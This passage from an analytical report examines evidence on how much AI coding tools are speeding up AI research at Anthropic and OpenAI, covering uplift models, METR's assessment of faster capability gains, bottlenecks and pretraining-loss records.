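2. Researchers used to spend half their time coding, about the median guess of the people Kwa asked.
3. AI has not made researchers better at anything other than coding.
4. Research output depends on coding and other work through a Cobb-Douglas function, the simplest model economists use for something that needs two inputs.
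5. Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

If *M* is the growth in code and *β* the share of time that coding used to take, the model gives

uplift = *M*^*β* = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The uplift depends heavily on the share *β*. If coding took only a third of researchers' time, the uplift would be exactly 2x, and if it took a quarter, 1.7x. Kwa keeps *β* at a half throughout and acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary it. The third premise is deliberately cautious. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise to 3.2x.

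The fourth premise matters least, though it looks the most arbitrary. Coding and other research work might be complements, so that more of one is useless without more of the other, or substitutes, so that more of one can make up for less of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is low for complements, high for substitutes and 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case. Kwa calculated the uplift for a range of *σ* values. The last column shows what the same formulas give for the later figure of 45x.

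| *σ* | Coding speedup implied by 8x | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift at 8x | Uplift at 45x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x | 3.7x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x | 6.7x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x | 12.2x |

If researchers produce 8x as much code, their estimated overall speedup is nearly the same whether coding and other work are complements or substitutes. If the two are complements, researchers soon have enough code and turn to other work, so they would produce 8x the code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. That speedup would also free a lot of time for their other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speedup per hour is enough to produce the same amount of code.

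The stability is partly a coincidence. Near *σ* = 1, the logarithm of the uplift changes with *σ* at a rate of about

*β*(1 − *β*) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*]

which is zero when *M* equals *e*², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure happened to be close to that. At 45x it no longer is, and the implied uplift ranges from under 4x to over 12x. The newest and most dramatic figure is therefore much less informative than the old one, even if every line is useful.

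### Objections to Kwa's argument

The first premise is the weakest. With coding taking up half of researchers' time, the uplift falls below 2x if useful code has grown less than 4x. The argument therefore fails if at least half of the new code is padding or serves no purpose.

Some of the extra code is certainly padding. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa divides the 8x increase in code per person at Anthropic by a middle value of 1.83, which gives 4.4x. With that figure, a version of the model in which AI speeds up important code less than minor code gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x. Kwa argues that padding can't explain most of the recent growth. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8x and 8x. By Kwa's account, the models behind the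 later rise didn't write much wordier code than earlier models.

Low-value code is harder to estimate. Kwa lists examples from METR, such as diagramming how a project's tasks depend on one another, or redoing all of a project's statistics to check a single result. In a larger example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were worth much less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's normal work.

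Because of the fifth premise, someone who is sure that coding can't substitute for thinking could reason backwards from the 8x figure and conclude that researchers are writing too much code. Kwa concedes that coding with AI is fun and that people may do more of it than research requires.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, commented that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and around half of it has very little value, useful code has grown only about 2.5x. That gives an uplift of 1.6x. Rush still finds 2x plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. It is also somewhat unclear whom the average covers, since Anthropic counts anyone who contributed code in the past year, including people who don't do research.

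Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x. METR's survey, which covered many people with weaker tools than Anthropic's, suggests 1.4x to 2x. An uplift of around 2x at Anthropic in spring 2026 fits both reasonably well, and the staff's median of 4x looks too high.

### Help with training runs

In February 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it described as its first to be instrumental in creating itself. The team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. This is feedback within a single model generation, because an unfinished model helped people finish it. But people had designed the training run, and OpenAI did not measure how much sooner the model was ready because of this help.

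A better-documented case is the training crash that Claude diagnosed at Anthropic in two hours. Claude changed one environment setting at a time until it found the cause, then reproduced the crash reliably before confirming the fix. Assuming eight-hour working days, this was 8 to 12 times as fast as the usual two to three days. The gain to the company may have been larger, since training jobs were crashing in the meantime.

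Anthropic chose the case as an example of its hardest category of task, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude succeeded on 76% of such tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The size of the increase is uncertain because a Claude model judged which attempts succeeded, and staff may have changed which problems they gave Claude.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change across the company's research organisation. In January the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few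 days.

OpenAI's most convincing measure may be the drop in requests for technical help, because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of their own productivity. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels, and OpenAI found no sign that they were asking elsewhere. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for people with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them so that it can work on other improvements. The change frees time for both the person with the problem and the expert who used to solve it.

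People still supervise much of the work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write. An agent-day is also not equivalent to a human day, so 3.1 agent-days per researcher does not mean that the organisation has quadrupled its workforce, and OpenAI does not claim that it has. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these measures do.

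### Review and compute as bottlenecks

When agents write most of the code, people still have to decide whether to trust it. An engineer who spent a tenth of the week reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight tenths of the week to read 8x as much with the same care. If the amount of code grew 45x, each week's code would take four and a half weeks to read. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict.

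The same thing happens outside programming. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that employees did. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) cites another finding from the same study, that agents spend 80% of an interactive session idle, waiting for a person. At that rate, an infinitely fast model would shorten the session by only 20%. People can get around this by running several sessions at once, but then they have more to read.

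Anthropic's answer is to have Claude review code too, and it now reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so a third is a good result, but the rest would still have got through. Automatic tests alone can't catch all the remaining problems. According to METR's *Notes*, a March 2026 study found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. Many Anthropic staff think that Claude's code has since become about as good as their own. If they are right, people could safely review less of it, which would ease this bottleneck.

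Compute is harder to get around, because researchers have to wait for chips to test a new idea, however quickly they write the code. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown a lot, so AI does not explain the whole increase. That month, new security rules limited where researchers could run OpenAI's Astra models, and the computing power allocated to those models for reinforcement learning fell by 59% within a week. Researchers shifted about 85% of the lost allocation to other models, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

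This is the main reason why a large uplift for each researcher can go with a much smaller gain for research as a whole. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of research = (uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With the same compute, Kwa's central uplift of 2.5x makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5x would make it twice as fast. The exponents are guesses, but the 1.7x result agrees with Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in that report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The staff's estimate of 4x would mean that research was already 2.1 times as fast in March.

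The 45x figure is much harder to reconcile with the report. If research was less than twice as fast, uplift was below 3.5x, and in Kwa's basic model useful code grew by less than about 12x. That would mean nearly three-fourths of the code written that quarter added nothing. Either that is roughly true, or research sped up more than Anthropic thought, or the model doesn't hold for that much code. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

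Growth in compute could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI. Kwa estimates that compute grows 3x a year, which under Greenblatt's rule would make research 1.6 times as fast after a year even with no uplift from AI. An uplift that stayed at 2.5x would add a similar speedup, but only once. For AI to keep accelerating research, each new model would have to raise the uplift further, and people would have to find enough time and chips to use it.

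## Whether capability has risen faster from one model to the next

If AI help compounds, models should improve at an increasing rate, and outsiders can look for this in test scores without knowing how researchers spend their time. A single test can't track this for long, because models can go from failing it to near-perfect scores in a year or two. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's version of this index, along with evidence it could not publish, to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Even people who accept that estimate disagree about how much of the speedup AI caused.

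### How the index works

ECI borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. Epoch AI chooses the numbers so that the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

comes as close as possible to the scores that models actually achieved. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 1, a model one unit more capable should score 73%, and a model two units more capable 88%. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page, explains, models and benchmarks share one scale, so a model's score can come from whichever benchmarks it has taken.

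Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November 2025, so the best score rose 24 points in 17 months, or about 17 points a year. Individual scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a range of 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, a difference equal to about five months of progress at that rate.

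A gain of ten points multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, whatever the model's starting score. A steeper line therefore means that models are improving faster on the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks. But ten points near the top of the scale may not add as much research ability as ten points near the bottom. The shape of the line also depends partly on the tests, because people write new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and companies train models on similar tasks.

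A one-time jump is also easy to mistake for a faster rate of improvement. Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year, and then one unusually large model adds an extra six points at once. The gain that year is 21 points, 1.4 times the usual amount, even if the rate was 15 points a year both before and after the jump. Only results from later models can show whether the faster rate lasted.

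### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the industry's best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

In the April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Checking predictions matters because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data without forecasting well.

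Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning. They started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models had. However, several curves that steepen continuously did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study can't rule out that progress was still accelerating.

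WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes any acceleration hard to detect.

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in ECI, so the dates don't fit perfectly. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum discussion of the similar break in time horizons, suggests that the break could reasonably be dated as late as mid-2024, and favours new reinforcement-learning methods as the explanation. Epoch AI says it cannot isolate one cause, because companies also began letting models use more computation per answer around the same time.

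Coding agents are an unlikely cause, because Anthropic did not release Claude Code until February 2025 and Claude had written only a few per cent of the company's code before then. The rate of progress therefore nearly doubled while AI contributed little to research. AI is one possible explanation for another doubling, but the doubling alone is not evidence for it.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

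In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR tried to identify how fast Anthropic's models were improving and why. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

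The data covered pretraining and reinforcement learning separately. According to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic also provided forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up research. This was far more than outsiders normally see, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself or ask to.

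Benchmark scores for those unreleased models were especially useful. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR placed the models on the timeline by the date most Anthropic employees could use them. A chart of public releases leaves out such models, even though they may already be helping to build their successors.

### METR's estimate of the speedup

Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect it to Epoch AI's public data, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. To measure acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR split the data at October 2025.

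| Analysis | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, with fewer unreleased models | about 1.7x |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

A rate of 1.9x would mean that Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores. METR got estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x when it changed other choices, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty. That assumption affects how far apart the best models appear, especially when they score nearly perfectly on many of the benchmarks. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so we can't blame the low estimates on a worse method.

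The ratio also depends on the earlier rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum thread with several redrawn versions of METR's chart, puts the recent slope at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15. If Anthropic's models had earlier been improving by 20 points a year, the same recent progress would be a speedup of only 1.45x. METR recognises this problem, since Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025. The estimate across all developers is lower, at 1.4x, and METR offers two explanations for this. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

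The overall judgement of 2x covers well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the METR team supported it. It also drew on evidence that METR could not publish, so the weaknesses of AECI do not refute it. Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected to find much acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. METR's researchers are therefore unlikely to have simply found what they expected.

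### AI's share of the speedup

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress was twice as fast and the 80% applies to the increase, Anthropic would have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

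METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted the details. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic also redacted.

The interviews suggest that AI could have helped by letting researchers run more experiments. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff saw early signs that it might soon. So most of the gain that METR attributes to AI came from people working with AI tools, not from AI systems building their successors.

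Doubling overall progress would require a much larger uplift for each researcher, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

1. Capability depends on training compute and on algorithmic efficiency. Compute did not grow faster than before, so efficiency must account for the whole speedup. If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency used to grow by a factor of *E*, efficiency must now grow 2 + ln 5 / ln *E* times as fast. That is 3.5 times as fast if *E* was 3, and 2.7 times as fast if *E* was 10. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
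2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute does not grow faster, researchers' output must rise by the square of the speedup in efficiency, or 4x to 9x.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so maintaining it takes more uplift over time. Cotra's rough estimate for October 2026 is 10x.

Under Greenblatt's rule, a 3.5x uplift was enough to double the speed of research. Cotra's figure is higher because capability progress also depends on training compute, which did not grow any faster.

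In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast, close to Cotra's figure. They voted with emoji, and METR considered the result very loose evidence. In March they had estimated 4x, when about 2x was more plausible. If they overestimated by the same proportion in October, the true uplift was about 6x, still within Cotra's range for the second step.

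In the private version of its August risk report, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2x, closer to 2x than the public version suggested. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra describes it, the company crosses this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI research is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed the company's early warning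 threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The public evidence can't settle whether the speedup is above 2x, because the plausible range is 1.3x to 3x.

### Bottlenecks and redactions

A twofold speedup could soon stall if experiments ran short of compute or ideas became much harder to find. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though it was not confident. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several bottlenecks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the overall finding significant despite such limits. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later.

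METR says that Anthropic's other redactions include important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts. Anthropic said that the details could help other developers speed up their work. This is a reasonable concern, because a method that doubles the rate of progress would be valuable to any competitor. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking METR's estimate of AI's share, which is the most important figure for judging whether the gains compound. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

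METR also disclosed problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The news agency AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. This summary omits that the result applies only to well-specified tasks. METR is unsure how far the gains extend to open-ended work, which includes much of research.

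### A late gain from reinforcement learning

In a comment on METR's assessment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist proposes an explanation for the 2024 acceleration in the industry's best ECI scores that does not depend on AI having helped. On this account, the acceleration was at OpenAI, whose ECI slope roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models and which soon held most of the records. Anthropic's slope did not change then but doubled in late 2025, and that change is visible even in public ECI scores.

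If AI had doubled the rate of progress again after reasoning models had already doubled it, the fastest company should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's rate seems to have doubled only once. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, about a year later. Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before their respective accelerations, so it is still improving slightly faster now, which allowed it to catch up.

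This fits METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. It also makes Anthropic's sudden speedup much less puzzling. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from spring 2026, Todd notes that Mythos Preview, for example, was far ahead of Anthropic's own trend but, by outside estimates, on trend for the industry. Catching up with a faster competitor would produce this pattern.

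But the explanation works only if Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning several months after adopting it, because the company released its first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025. That is possible, but outsiders would need Anthropic's compute records to confirm it.

The estimate of 1.4x for all developers is harder to explain. METR's baseline period began in March 2024, so nearly all of it came after the industry's acceleration. If Anthropic had merely caught up, the industry should have sped up little after October 2025. Some of the 1.4x could come from a slightly faster company taking the lead, and METR's other explanations, such as differences in tuning to benchmarks, could account for more. But METR, which saw separate data on reinforcement learning, attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen much faster since early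 2026, and reinforcement learning can't explain that because it happens after pretraining.

nostalgebraist's explanation is plausible for how Anthropic's acceleration began. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the acceleration continued through October 2026, though the public data can't rule it out.

### A jump with Mythos

Another explanation is the size of Mythos. Its price was about five times that of Anthropic's previous best model, so Todd infers that it was about five times as large. A company can make such a leap by using a year or two of normal growth in compute at once, but it can't do so every few months. In spring 2026 Todd thought that this and simple catching up were the most likely explanations, and that AI's effect on researchers was too small to account for the result.

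That spring, Anthropic said people had made the advances behind Mythos without significant help from AI, but admitted it could not publicly support this in much detail. On AECI, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend. Opus 4.7, a smaller model released soon afterwards, was only one point above that trend. If Anthropic's methods had suddenly become much better, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too.

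METR's scores for unreleased models are evidence against a one-time jump with no change in slope. The scores of several later models kept rising along the steeper line, whereas after a one-time jump they would have returned to the old slope. Mowshowitz thinks one could still argue for a single jump and an unchanged slope from the public models alone, but that the internal models make this argument untenable.

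dprkay combines the two explanations. A jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits METR's data quite well. The slope is 1.69 times as steep if the change starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. On this view AI may still have accelerated progress, but by less than METR's main figure implies, since part of the 1.9x came from a single large model.

METR did not find faster growth in training compute, which it should have seen if Mythos had used an unusually large amount. This complicates the argument for a jump. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on the normal trend for compute while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. In that case, Mythos would look like a jump only by comparison with models that used less compute.

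The Opus models have since improved even faster than the Mythos models, at about 35 points a year compared with 27 to 29. They can't keep this up for long without overtaking the larger Mythos models. dprkay thinks the Opus models may be catching up partly because Anthropic can now distil them from Mythos. A trend that includes both families therefore mixes new capability with existing capability copied into cheaper models.

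### From internal use to a better successor

An AI system can affect its successors' capability and test scores only some time after a company starts using it. Researchers first have to learn how to work with it. They then use it to find an improvement, check that the improvement works at larger scale, and include it in a training run that may last for months.

The delay depends on the kind of improvement. A better reinforcement-learning task can go into post-training fairly quickly, but a better pretraining method has to wait for the next model the company trains from scratch. dprkay guesses that algorithmic improvements take three to six months longer to appear if they affect pretraining. Outside companies that sell training data and tasks also need time to start using the newer models.

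Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If staff used it to find a better pretraining method in May, and that method took four to seven months to reach a finished model, it would first affect scores between September and December. METR's assessment ended in October, so the data could include little of Mythos's effect on pretraining. Mythos certainly didn't cause an acceleration that began in October 2025.

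Only the AI systems available in mid-2025 could have contributed to that acceleration. Anthropic's staff estimated in August 2025 that AI made them 50% more productive. Even if they did not overestimate, Greenblatt's rule implies that this would make research only about 1.25 times as fast with the same compute. AI alone is therefore unlikely to have doubled the rate of progress at the start, which supports METR's view that other factors mattered then. METR's later estimate is more plausible because by October 2026 the models had had a year to improve and to affect their successors.

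The delay can make compounding look weaker than it is. If each generation of AI speeds up research but the effect appears half a year later, today's scores reflect the help researchers had six months ago. But the delay also limits how fast improvement can compound, unless AI shortens training runs and the time researchers need to test ideas.

### Predictions for the next models

The explanations imply different slopes for the next year. The table starts from the recent slope of 29 AECI points a year. For the Mythos explanation, it multiplies the earlier slope of about 15 by dprkay's 1.63. The last row illustrates a case where AI doubles the rate of progress again over a year.

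| Explanation | Gain in the first six months | Gain in the next six months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late gain from reinforcement learning | 14.5 | 14.5 | 29 |
| Jump with Mythos, then a moderate slope | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Compounding acceleration | 17 | 25 | 42 |

After six months, the predictions differ by less than the uncertainty in a single model's score on the public index. A year may be enough to tell them apart, if enough benchmarks are still hard for the best models. A second large jump with a much bigger model would support the Mythos explanation. If the reinforcement-learning explanation is right, progress could even slow down, because reinforcement learning, according to dprkay, already takes such a large share of training compute that the share may be unable to double again.

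A constant uplift from AI would produce the same straight line as the first row, so Anthropic's scores alone can't separate those two causes. OpenAI's scores could help, because OpenAI also uses coding agents heavily and has already had its gain from reinforcement learning. If AI is the main cause at Anthropic, the slope of OpenAI's scores should rise a second time.

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR's two straight lines show only one change of slope, which could also reflect a recurring gain. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently. Two increases in slope within a year would be better evidence of compounding, but the estimate depends on the exact scores of a few models, and dprkay acknowledges that the pattern may be noise.

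## Whether pretraining itself has sped up

A capability score combines the effects of pretraining, post-training and the computation a model spends on each answer, so a faster rise in the score doesn't show which of them improved. Pretraining loss measures only pretraining. Companies rarely publish it because competitors can use it to see where they stand, but OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic followed on 4 December. OpenAI's loss has fallen several times faster since early 2026 than before, a much sharper change than METR found in Anthropic's capability scores. AI may have caused this, or OpenAI may have been making up for two poor years.

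### What the loss measures

A pretrained model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". After doing this for all *n* tokens in the test text, the tester takes the natural logarithm of each probability *p*, averages them and reverses the sign:

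log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to this score, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) relies on a result from information theory that prediction and compression are equivalent. A program with a model that predicts most of a text correctly can store the text in very little space, because it needs to record only what the model fails to predict. Lowering log-perplexity from 0.99 to 0.76 reduces the bits per token from 1.43 to 1.10, which would make the stored file 23% smaller.

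The loss has several advantages over benchmark scores as a measure of pretraining. Benchmark questions can leak into the training data, and companies train their models on similar tasks. OpenAI instead tests its models on a fixed sample of its own source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a talk by that model's developers, reports that OpenAI's researchers considered this code their best test because they knew it was not public. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* recounts that the same team preferred loss to benchmarks. The loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning or the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

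Although loss is a purer measure of pretraining, it can fall without better research, such as when a company trains a larger model for longer. Because the test text is code, loss can also fall when the training data contains more code, even if the model gets no better at predicting medical or legal text. Raschka mentions the share of code in the data as one of the unglamorous choices that may still produce gains.

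### How loss depends on compute

Researchers can predict the loss of a large model from much smaller ones. *Scaling Laws*, a textbook chapter, describes how loss falls smoothly as a developer increases the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the relationship is close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues published an early version of these laws in 2020. A simple form is

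loss = *E* + *A* / *C*^*α*

where *C* is the training compute and *A* and *α* are constants that researchers estimate from small runs. *E* is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because some of the text is unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. The absolute drop therefore gets smaller every time, and if compute grows at a constant rate, a chart of loss over time should gradually flatten.

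Better methods lower the loss, as extra compute does, and Cotra notes that Anthropic has called them "compute multipliers". A chart of loss over time reflects only effective compute, the product of training compute and these multipliers, so it can't show how much of an improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods.

Efficiency can also improve while loss stays flat. A developer that finds a better method may use it to train a smaller model to the same loss, because smaller models cost less to run. For the same reason, developers often train a small model on far more data than would minimize loss for a given amount of compute.

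### OpenAI's record

The published record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures. The last column of the table shows the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the correct token.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
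| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

These differences look small for models so far apart in ability because even weak models correctly predict most tokens in a program, such as a closing bracket or a variable name that has already appeared. The improvement comes mostly from tokens that require some understanding of what the program does.

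Most of the fall in loss after GPT-4 came in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Loss began to fall with GPT-5.3. The earlier exception is GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 in 2026. OpenAI's models became far more capable between 2023 and late 2025, but on this evidence nearly all of the improvement came from post-training.

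According to overfeed.news, Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, similar to its recent rush of new results in mathematics. This forecast comes from a senior employee of a company that sells AI. It is also a reason to doubt that AI was already making fundamental pretraining discoveries in early 2026, since Pachocki would have every reason to mention them.

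### METR's estimate of a sevenfold speedup

METR's Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models, plotted against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out OpenAI's newest internal model, whose loss is even lower. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

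The ratio is less certain than the change in direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since updated its post to say that loss fell four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend. The earlier slope is so close to zero that small errors in it change the ratio a lot. If loss had really been falling by 0.039 a year instead of 0.022, the same progress in 2026 would be a fourfold speedup.

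A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could cause an error of about that size. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o a newer one, and OpenAI's figures may not correct for the difference. If the newer tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A model as good as GPT-4 would then score 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide about 0.05 of improvement between 2023 and 2025, or roughly 0.015 a year over the period before the break. Correcting for it would reduce the speedup from seven times to about four, but would not explain why loss fell so quickly in 2026.

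OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this. An artifact would have to affect several successive models in 2026 but not the earlier ones. The growing amount of AI-written code could have that effect. If the sample contains code that OpenAI's agents wrote, newer models trained on similar code would predict it more accurately. Measuring loss on a second hidden dataset, such as unpublished prose from before 2022, would settle most of these doubts.

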